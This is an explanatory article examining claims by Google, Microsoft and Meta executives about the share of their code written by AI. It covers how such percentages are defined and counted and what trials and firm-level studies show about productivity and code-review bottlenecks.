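# Big tech CEOs' claims about the share of code written by AI

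## What did Pichai and Nadella say, and how have the figures changed?

Large software companies now use AI to write much of their code, and since October 2024 three of their chief executives have made widely quoted statements about this. Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors on 29 October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that his company would have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer, a programmer who completes well-defined tasks without close supervision. Satya Nadella of Microsoft estimated on 29 April 2025 that software had written 20–30% of the code his company stores.

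Pichai and Nadella were both describing an AI code share, which is the percentage of a body of code that a company attributes to AI. Google has since raised its figure to 75%. The statements use terms such as "new code", "checked in" and "accepted", which have fairly definite meanings in programming but mean very little to non-programmers.

### How code gets into a product

Code is text that gives a computer instructions in a programming language, such as Python or C++. A company keeps its code in a repository, or "repo", which holds the current version of every file and the history of changes to it. Engineers normally change a product by editing the code in the repository, and the company then builds the product from that code.

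Suppose an engineer who works on a map service has to add a button for reporting a closed road. She writes some new lines of code, changes some old ones, and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. She then sends her edits to a colleague for code review. The colleague reads them and may ask for corrections. The edits enter the repository only after the colleague approves them. Programmers call this last step checking in, or committing, and the result is checked-in code. If the button later crashes the map, the team can undo the change, which is called a rollback.

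Engineers mostly use AI at the writing stage, through code completion or coding agents. Code completion, the older of the two, suggests the next characters or lines as the engineer types. She presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. She has usually already decided what to write, so the tool saves her keystrokes. With a coding agent, she describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again when they fail and returns a finished change for her to judge.

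Code from either source still has to pass review before check-in at companies that keep to that rule. A line "written by AI" may be one that an engineer had fully planned but didn't type, or one that no person had thought about until review. A share of 30% could describe a company full of engineers using completion, or one where agents do nearly a third of the programming. "Accepted" is similarly ambiguous, since an engineer can accept a suggestion with a keystroke or a whole change in review.

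### Google: from a quarter to three quarters

Google's executives gave at least five figures in the eighteen months after October 2024.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" | New code that engineers have "reviewed and accepted" |
| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | "well over 30% now" | Checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
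| October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | "All code", probably meaning new code |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | About 50% | Google's code |
| 22 April 2026 | Pichai | 75% in his written statement; "nearly 75%" on stage | New code, AI-generated and "approved by engineers" |

The percentages may not measure the same thing, because the descriptions of them changed. In Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024), the company's transcript of the first statement, AI *generates* the code. Six months later, in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalled the old number from memory ("I think, the last time I said a number, it was, like, 25%") and applied it to checked-in code that *involves* accepted AI suggestions. Read strictly, that is a wider category, because it includes a hundred-line change in which the engineer accepted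 one suggestion, even though AI generated very little of it. Pichai was answering a question live and may well have meant the same statistic both times, but the transcripts don't show whether he did.

When Ashkenazi said "all code" in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), she almost certainly meant new code. Taken literally, the phrase would cover everything in Google's repository, including code that engineers wrote long before AI coding tools existed, and AI could hardly have produced half of that by 2025. Pichai's statement of April 2026 supports this reading. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported that he compared the 75% with 50% the previous fall, and both percentages concerned new code.

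The share also rose unevenly. It grew by more than five points in the first six months of the series and by about 15 in the next six. It then barely moved between October 2025 and February 2026, and jumped by about 25 points in the following eleven weeks or so. Engineers may have taken up coding agents very quickly in early 2026. Pichai's account supports this explanation. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) quotes him describing the workflow as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents where they had once written prompts for an AI to complete. But Ashkenazi may also have been repeating an autumn figure in February, which would mean the rise was smoother than it looks in the table. A change in the method of counting would also produce a jump. None of the quoted statements came with a method, so an outsider can't tell which explanation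 is correct.

The overall trend is much easier to believe than any single change in the figures. EconoTimes cites a survey by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, of 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These are guesses about their own work, and "significantly assisted" is a broad criterion, but a figure near half for Google that autumn does not seem out of line with them.

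By October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the number useful. When the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked him to update the old 25% figure, he declined. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter's account of the interview, quotes him as replying, "That number in our world today is like meaningless", because AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google touches. Instead, he reported that rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its new AI model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) likewise reported that the company now tracks productivity and quality. On 21 October, EconoTimes was still giving 75% as Google's figure.

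His argument has some force. If an engineer and an agent spend an afternoon revising the same file, there may be no clear answer to who wrote a particular line. But the argument also applies, at least in part, to the earlier figures. Engineers were already editing AI suggestions in 2024, and Google still reported a percentage.

### Microsoft: "maybe 20%, 30%"

At LlamaCon, Meta's conference for developers who use its Llama models, Zuckerberg asked Nadella on stage roughly how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. Nadella answered that it was "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today".

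Transcriptions of the rest of Nadella's sentence differ around the words "some of our projects". In the version that CNBC printed, he continued "and some of our projects are probably all written by software". On that reading, AI wrote 20–30% of the code across the company and probably all of the code in some projects. If he said "in" instead of "and", the range describes only some of Microsoft's projects, and he gave no figure for the whole company. His spoken grammar allows either reading. Most reports took the range as company-wide, which is probably what he intended, but the quote is a weak basis for any precise claim.

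Pichai spoke of new code, while Nadella spoke of code "inside of our repos", which, taken literally, means all the code Microsoft stores. Microsoft has been accumulating code since the 1970s, so saying that AI wrote a fifth or more of it would be a much bigger claim than Google's. It is hard to see how AI tools only a few years old could have written that much, so Nadella probably meant recent code. Either way, the common comparison of "Google 30%, Microsoft 30%" for the spring of 2025 sets a statistic that Pichai had on hand against a rough range that Nadella gave on stage.

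Nadella added that AI did better in Python than in C++. Python programs tend to be short and readable, and Python manages memory automatically. C++ leaves much of that to the programmer, whose mistakes can crash a program or open a security hole. Large, old and performance-critical systems, including Windows, contain a great deal of C and C++. So in 2025, a Microsoft team starting a new Python service could have had a very different share of AI-written code from a team maintaining an operating system, and Nadella's "20%, 30%" might not have been accurate for either team.

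A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had gone further, predicting on the podcast *20VC* that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years, or by 2030. He did not expect the profession to end, and thought the more interesting part of authorship would remain with people. The forecast sounded bold in the spring of 2025, but a year later Google reported that AI was generating 75% of its new code. Scott's number no longer looks extravagant for a firm like Google, although the last twenty points may come more slowly than the first seventy-five. His forecast covered all code, however, and Google is one company with its own AI laboratory.

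### Investors, customers and the record

Most of Google's figures come from earnings calls, the quarterly conferences in which a listed company reports its results and takes questions from financial analysts. The day after Pichai's first statement, McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, noted that some people accused the technology giants of "blowing AI smoke on earnings calls" by praising the benefits of enormous spending without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings. Pichai's sentence about code was well suited to answering that complaint. He introduced it by telling investors that the use of AI in coding "is boosting productivity and efficiency", and followed it by saying that this helped engineers "do more and move faster".

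Ashkenazi used the figure more pointedly in October 2025, when a JP Morgan analyst asked where she could find savings in Alphabet's core costs to offset the growth of infrastructure and depreciation (the yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its working life). On that call, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to between $91 billion and $93 billion and reported that depreciation had grown 41% in a year. Ashkenazi mentioned slower growth in headcount and better use of office space, then gave the AI code share as an example of how the company used AI to "drive further productivity". She did not say how many hours or dollars this had saved, and the share alone is weak evidence of savings.

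Both companies also sell AI coding tools. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot is among the best-known coding assistants. Google sells access to its Gemini models, and in the prepared remarks where he first gave the share, Pichai also announced that Gemini had become available in GitHub Copilot. He gave the "nearly 75%" figure in April 2026 at Cloud Next, Google's conference for its cloud customers, where a high share inside Google also helps promote its products. According to The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, one example that accompanied the figure was a team that used Antigravity, Google's own platform for coding agents, to go from an idea to a prototype app in a few days.

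The commercial stake has since grown. In July, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters as cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pichai had conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing the AI race. Three months later, Pichai said the new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had cut rollbacks by a third. His move from code share to rollbacks may be an honest response to a worn-out statistic. It may also be promotional, since a share already at 75% has little room to rise, while a one-third drop in rollbacks gives Google a new way to advertise the model.

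It seems unlikely that Alphabet invented its figures. Pichai and Ashkenazi spoke on the record to investors, and Alphabet published the transcripts. Its calls open with a warning that some statements are forward-looking and may not come true, but "today, more than a quarter" describes the present, and a listed company that misstates present facts to its shareholders risks lawsuits and action by regulators. The vague wording does give the companies latitude, since it would be hard to prove a percentage wrong when nobody has said exactly what it is a percentage of. Scott's forecast carried even less risk because it was a prediction made on a podcast.

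Unlike Nadella's estimate, Google's figures are also supported by measurements that its engineers published before Pichai first told investors that AI generated a quarter of new code. The engineers reported how much code their completion tools supplied and gave the formula they used.

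## What does a share of code written by AI measure?

The only formula that Google, Microsoft or Meta seems to have published for an AI code share comes from the engineers who build Google's internal programming tools. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, applied it to code completion four months before Pichai's first statement to investors:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

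A character is a single letter, digit, space or punctuation mark. Accepted AI characters are those that enter a file when an engineer accepts a suggestion. Text she pastes in from elsewhere does not count at all.

By this formula, Google's share was 50% in June 2024, meaning the completion tool supplied as many characters as the engineers typed. The acceptance rate was 37%. That rate counts suggestions rather than characters, and only those that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer wasn't typing. The share can therefore rise without a higher acceptance rate if the tool makes more suggestions or longer ones.

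Something like that must have happened at Google. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, reported that single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of code among more than 10,000 of the company's developers, who accepted 25% of them. Suggestions longer than one line added another 0.6%. In the two years that followed, the acceptance rate rose by about half and the share rose roughly sixteenfold. (The comparison is approximate, since the 2022 post did not spell out its denominator.)

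The average single-line suggestion that engineers accepted in 2022 was 21 characters long, the length of `return map.getZoom();`, which gets a map's zoom level. If AI supplies half the characters by finishing lines like that one, it has done much less than half of the programming. Chandra and Tabachnyk themselves called the statistic "a rough measure of impact".

### From 50% to "more than a quarter"

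Pichai's figure of October 2024 was about half the 50% that his engineers had published on Google's research blog in June, so he evidently wasn't choosing the most impressive number available. The gap had widened by January 2025, when *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) gave an updated result from the same formula of 67% of characters, with an acceptance rate of 38%.

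Google does not appear to have explained the difference, and it has not publicly defined the 75% it announced in April 2026. One possible explanation is that Pichai's figure has a larger denominator. Suppose the engineer on the map service writes a change by typing 600 characters, accepting 600 from the completion tool and pasting 800 from another file. She then asks a coding agent to write tests for the change, and it adds 6,000 characters, which the company counts as accepted AI characters.

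| | Google's formula | Pasted text included |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's tests | 600 ÷ 1,200 = 50% | 600 ÷ 2,000 = 30% |
| After the agent's tests | 6,600 ÷ 7,200 = 92% | 6,600 ÷ 8,000 = 82.5% |

In the first row, the choice of whether to count pasted text moves the share by 20 points for the same code. For pasting to explain Google's whole gap between 50% and 25%, pasted text would have to make up half of all new code, or more than half if the completion share had already started rising towards 67% by October. That is a lot, but programmers often copy code, and moving a block from one file to another may also count as pasting.

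Other differences could have contributed. Pichai may have counted code from every source, including languages and editors that the completion tool did not cover. He may also have counted it later, since the formula counts a suggestion when an engineer accepts it, whereas Pichai described code that engineers had "reviewed and accepted". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* treats that wording as more interesting than the percentage, because it meant that no AI-generated code reached Google's products without human review. If the wording also describes how Google counted, suggestions that engineers accepted but deleted before review would not have been included. All of this is guesswork because Google has not published a definition.

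The second row of the table matters more for the recent figures. The engineer typed as much as before and made the same decisions about how the button should work, but AI's share rose from 50% to 92%. Agents can produce far more code than anyone can type, so they can raise AI's share quickly without replacing any human work.

Google's rise from 50% to 75% is open to the same doubt. If people kept writing the same amount of code, AI's output tripled and the total doubled. If the total stayed the same, people wrote half as much as before. These two cases would mean very different things for the company's engineers.

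### New code and existing code

Google's figure is a share of new code, while Nadella's words literally describe a share of all the code in Microsoft's repositories. These two shares can differ widely even when AI does the same amount of work.

A company with 100 million lines of code, growing by 10% a year, would have 121 million lines after two years, of which 21 million would be additions. If AI wrote 30% of the additions, it would have written 6.3 million lines, or about 5% of the whole. Even if AI wrote every added line, its share would be only 17%, below Nadella's range. If AI kept writing 30% of additions, its share of the whole would take more than eleven years to reach 20%.

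The calculation unrealistically assumes that nobody deletes or replaces old code. But suppose engineers also replaced 20 million of the original lines over the two years, and AI wrote 30% of those replacements too. Its share of all the code would then be about 10%, still well below the 30% that the literal reading implies.

Nadella's range makes more sense for individual projects. A repository started in 2024 contains no old code, so AI's share of the whole repository is its share of the new code. This fits the narrower version of his sentence, which describes only some of Microsoft's projects. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on how companies can check code written by agents, interprets him as meaning some repositories, and warns that his figure and Pichai's 75% "are not the same measurements".

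The distinction between new code and all code is easy to lose in retelling. The headline on McKenna's October 2024 article put AI's share at over 25% of "Google's code", although the article itself correctly said "new code".

### Edits, tests and older tools

Engineers often change the code an AI suggests. If an engineer accepts a 100-character suggestion, deletes 40 characters and types 30 of her own, a company that counts at acceptance records 100 AI characters, while one that counts at check-in records 60. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of 53,600 edits, separately measures how much of each AI completion remains after a series of edits and how much of the final code the developer added. Both measures use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

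Google has also used this kind of method for a different sort of work. Its advertising business identified users, campaigns and other items by 32-bit numbers and was going to run out of them, so engineers had to convert the numbers to 64 bits in tens of thousands of places. An AI tool wrote the first version of each change, and Nikolov and colleagues compared it, character by character, with the version that engineers committed. They found that the AI had entirely written 80% of the modifications in the committed changes. In most cases, a person had to revert at least some of the AI's work because it was wrong or unnecessary.

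That 80% and the 67% for code completion are both measures of AI's share of code at Google, and they appear in the same paper. The 80% applies to one large, repetitive project in which the AI wrote the first draft of everything, and it accounts for later corrections. The 67% covers everyday typing and does not account for later corrections.

The share also depends on what kind of code the AI writes. Tests and boilerplate, the routine code that follows a standard pattern, tend to be long and repetitive. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 75% of respondents said their team or company used AI to generate tests, and 59% of those who used it this way rated it very or extremely effective. Only 42% gave it that rating for adding to or updating the functions of existing code. If AI does best at bulky, fairly predictable code, a share measured in lines or characters will probably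 overstate its part in the harder work.

Software was producing code long before language models could. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate propose updates to the outside libraries a product depends on. LinearB's *Bot Automation Report* found that bots created 13.3% of the code submissions at organisations that used them. For years, Google has used programs that follow fixed rules to make very large changes to its code, and its editors offered rule-based completions before AI ones.

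A company has to decide how to count the output of conventional code generators. If it counts that code as AI-written, the share is well above zero even before a language model has written anything. Including the code only in the total lowers AI's share. Nadella's phrase, "written by software", literally covers both conventional code generators and language models. He was answering a question about AI and presumably meant AI, but an engineer collecting the data for him could have taken the phrase literally and included both.

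Finally, a company may count every change that involves AI, as Pichai's wording of April 2025 would allow. If engineers make ten changes of 100 lines each and AI writes ten lines in every one, AI has written 10% of the code but contributed to 100% of the changes. Researchers who compare AI's code with people's need a more precise measure. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) divides the problems found in jointly written code according to how much each side contributed. If AI wrote 70% of a piece of code, a problem in it counts as 0.7 of a problem for AI and 0.3 for the human author.

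### Block, Sonar, JetBrains and other counts

Published figures from outside Google and Microsoft use still other units. Block (2026), the payments company behind Square and Cash App, reported in June that its Builderbot system merged about 1,500 pull requests a week, or about 15% of all changes to its production code. A pull request is a set of edits that someone submits to be reviewed and added to the codebase. Block was therefore counting changes rather than lines, so a one-word correction counts as much as a new feature.

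Block's 15% covers a single tool, so the gap between it and Google's 75% doesn't show that Block has been slow to adopt AI. Block also said that all its engineers regularly use AI, so many of the remaining 8,500 or so weekly changes must contain AI-written code too. Block gave no figure for the share of code written by all its AI tools combined.

Another estimate is based on functions, which are named blocks of code that each do a particular job. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a study by Daniotti and colleagues of the commits of 170,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The study estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was generating 29–30% of the Python functions written by contributors in the United States. This is close to Pichai's "more than a quarter" from the same autumn, and it doesn't depend on how a company words its claim. However, the researchers had to tell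 AI-written functions from human ones after the fact, and they covered only Python, a language Nadella said AI was good at.

The surveys ask developers to estimate their own shares. Sonar's 42% average for 2025 comes from the 979 people who answered its question about code share that October. Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, so the average is higher than it would be if non-users were included.

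Sonar's question groups code that AI wrote entirely with code that AI helped with significantly. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) separates them. The company, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said that agents had fully generated about 47% of it, and that they had written about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% without any.

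These figures add up to 112% because JetBrains had respondents choose ranges, such as 21–40%, and used the middle of each range to calculate averages. A developer whose true figures were 45%, 45% and 10% would have been counted as 50.5%, 50.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111.5%. The results are good enough to show rough proportions, but a difference of a few points means little.

An executive could use the same answers to say that AI writes 47% of code, counting only what agents produce alone, or that it is involved in 73%, counting everything except the 27% that people write unaided. Both statements would be defensible, so an executive who wanted a high number could report 73% without making anything up.

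Developers also vary widely around the average. About 22% said agents generated more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI. The developers JetBrains classed as manual coders, nearly a quarter of the sample, still wrote about three quarters of their code by hand.

The average developer's share also differs from AI's share of all the code that developers produce. If one person writes 1,000 lines by hand and another gets 9,000 lines from agents, the average of their personal shares is 50%, but AI has written 90% of the code. Heavy users of agents probably produce more code than other people, in which case surveys of this kind understate AI's share of the total.

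EconoTimes describes a survey for the software company New Relic in which 67% of 200 American technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code output between 51% and 75%. They counted code that AI had "generated or significantly refactored" (reorganised without changing what it does), and they all worked at companies that already used AI in software engineering. New Relic published the results in June 2026, eight months after Sonar's fieldwork. The higher estimates could be due to the choice of companies, the managers' distance from the code or a real increase in the meantime. An average of these estimates, Sonar's 42% and Google's 75% would not describe any group of programmers.

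### Following one company over time

Many of these difficulties shrink when a company applies one definition to its own code year after year. The best public example is Google, where the share of code that came from its completion tool rose from 50% to 67% between June 2024 and January 2025. Google used the same formula both times, so a change in the treatment of pasted text can't be the cause. The acceptance rate barely moved, from 37% to 38%, so engineers were about as selective as before.

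The share of code written by AI is a fairly good measure of adoption. Logs can record it automatically for thousands of engineers, which is more dependable than asking people to remember. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 6% of their code in 2023, 19% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. The upward trend is surely right, but few people can recall what fraction of their code came from a tool two years earlier.

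A constant definition also lets a company compare its teams. JetBrains found that developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript got 54–55% of their code from agents, while those who mainly use C or C++ wrote 38% entirely by hand. A company that found a similar split in its own logs would know which teams had taken up agents and could ask the others why they hadn't.

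## Does a higher share mean that more software gets built?

A company can know exactly how much of its code AI writes without knowing whether its engineers get more done. In June 2025, Sundar Pichai called the share and the productivity gain "two different things" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said that around 30% of Google's code used AI suggestions, but that the most important metric was engineering velocity, Google's name for the pace of its engineering work. Google estimated that AI had raised velocity by 10%.

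Google bases its estimate of a 10% gain on the engineering hours that its AI tools free up each week. For someone who works 40 hours, that is about four hours. Pichai called the gain "a massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. In a company with 30,000 engineers, it would be like hiring 3,000 more.

Google repeated both figures that August. In *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*, Fitzpatrick (2025) credited the 10% gain to AI's help with code review, testing and migrations (moving code to a new system or format) as well as with writing code. Some of the gain therefore came from work that isn't counted in the share of AI-written code, and the AI-written 30% may have contributed less than 10%. The estimate is also old, since Google's share has risen to 75% and its engineers have moved from code completion to agents.

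### How 30% of the code can become 10% more output

A simple formula shows why the two numbers can be so far apart:

time saved = f × s × (1 − r)

Here f is the fraction of working time that engineers spend writing code, s is AI's share of the code, and r is the fraction of the saved typing time that they spend prompting the AI and checking its work. Suppose f is 0.4, s is 0.3 and r is 0.25. The time saved is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.75, or 9%. Engineers can then do the same work in 91% of the time, so their output per hour is about 10% higher than without AI. If AI's share rises to 75% and nothing else changes, they save 22.5% of their time, and their output per hour is about 29% higher than without AI.

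These values are illustrative, and many others would also produce Google's 10%. But 0.4 is a reasonable guess for f, because software engineers spend much of the week on design, meetings, review and diagnosing failures. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), only 36% of the 96 Google engineers studied reported spending five or more hours a day on coding activities, which include more than typing new code.

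The value of r matters at least as much as the share. The table keeps f at 0.4 and shows the change in output per hour.

| AI's share of code | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10% | +3% | −3% |
| 75% | +29% | +8% | −7% |

When r is above 1, prompting and checking take longer than typing the code would have, so AI slows the engineer down. A company where AI writes 75% of the code but checking is slow gains 8%, less than the 10% gained by a company where AI writes 30% and checking is quick. If a company's share rises because its engineers are giving AI harder tasks, r may rise too.

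The formula assumes that engineers would otherwise have written the AI's code themselves, and that each line would have taken them about the same time. Neither is quite true, because agents also add code that nobody would have typed, and routine code is quick to write by hand. The formula also assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before. If so, even an AI that wrote all the code and needed no checking would save only 40% of working time, which would raise output per hour by 67%.

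That last assumption doesn't hold for coding agents. An agent that runs tests and tracks down bugs also saves time in the other 60% of the week, so the gain could exceed 67%. The gain could also be much smaller than the formula predicts if the extra code makes more work for the engineers who review it.

### Randomised trials

In June and July 2024, Paradis and her colleagues tried to measure the effect directly. They gave 96 engineers the same task, building a service to log messages from a fake product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of existing code. Half the engineers, chosen at random, used three AI features in Google's code editor, and the other half switched them off. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group was faster because it had better programmers.

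Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The result fits Google's company-wide estimate fairly well. If tasks like this one fill 40% of an engineer's week, a 21% reduction would save about 8% of the week and raise output per hour by about 9%. The trial stopped timing when the engineer finished, so it did not measure any extra work for reviewers.

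*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with access to a code-completion assistant completed about 26% more tasks than those without it. The margin of error is again wide, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

A third trial had the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, followed 16 developers working on open-source projects they already knew well. They listed real tasks from those projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). An expert who knows exactly what to change in a familiar file has little to gain from an AI's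 draft and still has to check it, so r could easily have been above 1 in this group.

All three results involve tools that are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

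By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial very hard to run. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One reported leaving out work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models do cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the trial can't show how large the acceleration is. People still cite the 19% slowdown as an argument against AI coding tools in general, although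 it no longer supports that argument.

### From more code to more software

Trials of this kind measure how long individual tasks take, not whether a company finishes more software. The best evidence on that question comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

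Chen and Stratton estimated the effects of AI tools by comparing the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted them yet or never did. Their estimates are right only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is plausible, though a firm trying to grow quickly might also push for faster legal approval.

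| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; above 12% ruled out |

Chen and Stratton counted finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. Agents clearly increased the amount of code, but the number of resolved tasks barely changed. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

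Although the increase in output was not statistically significant, the data are compatible with an increase of nearly 12% as well as with none. A firm with a true gain of 10%, like the one Google estimated in 2025, would therefore be consistent with the data. The data do rule out that 30% more code gave the typical firm 30% more software.

Chen and Stratton also found no clear effect on jobs. They could rule out that agents reduced a firm's total employment by more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could have eliminated one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it.

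Research on individual developers found larger effects, but these also shrank between writing code and releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub to compare developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Code completion raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but downloads and user reviews did not, so many of the extra apps seem to have had few or no users.

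Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In a standard textbook model with that elasticity, where AI and people start out equally important, doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because the amount of human effort then limits output.

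An elasticity estimated from past data describes how people worked at the time. If agents take over testing or review, some of what the model counts as human effort becomes AI effort, and the limit changes. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data may also have needed more time to benefit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company that told its developers to double their output, found that a developer's merged pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. A firm that bought agents in late 2025 would not have reached that point by March 2026. However, the developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the most enthusiastic users may have merged more partly for other reasons, and merged pull requests measure the number of changes rather than the amount of useful software.

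### Why code review holds things up

Suppose a team writes 50 changes a week and can review 60. If agents help it write 100 but reviewers work at the same speed, the team can merge only 60 a week. It writes twice as many changes but merges only 20% more, and the review queue grows by 40 changes every week.

Chen and Stratton's data show signs of this after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. The increases in comments and revisions suggest that the code itself needed more work, so volume was not the only problem. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) says the new version still supports his argument that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

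The delays also affect companies that are very good at using AI. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She said writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

A team can shorten the queue by reviewing less carefully. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught enough of the mistakes, or human review may have been catching fewer than people assumed. There may also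 be damage that takes longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

Elsewhere, quality does seem to have suffered. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. A trend like this can't show that AI caused the bugs, but a connection seems likely.

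AI reviewers are the obvious remedy, but results so far are mixed. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) summarises a November study by Kaia Newman and three co-authors, who surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Developers thought AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. People with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try AI review, in which case the survey could have missed a real benefit.

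### The fast migration and the slow reviews at Google

Google's best example of a large gain is a code migration. When Pichai announced the 75% share in April 2026, he said that agents had helped the company complete one particularly complex migration six times faster. Semafor called such time spans "pretty impossible to fact-check". A gain of this size is believable for repetitive work like Google's 64-bit conversion, especially when tests can show whether each edit worked. But this is a single example, chosen by a chief executive who was also selling the tools. If migrations took up 5% of Google's engineering time, making all of them six times faster would save only about 4% of the company's engineering time.

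Some Google engineers describe a different experience. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (June 2026) reported on dozens of jokes from an internal message board. One showed the author of a huge AI-written change as a dancing Barbie and the reviewers as a haunted-looking J. Robert Oppenheimer. An employee told the site that AI had relieved the bottleneck of writing code but "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing, build times and human review. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 individual tasks, but finishing the job took as long as ever.

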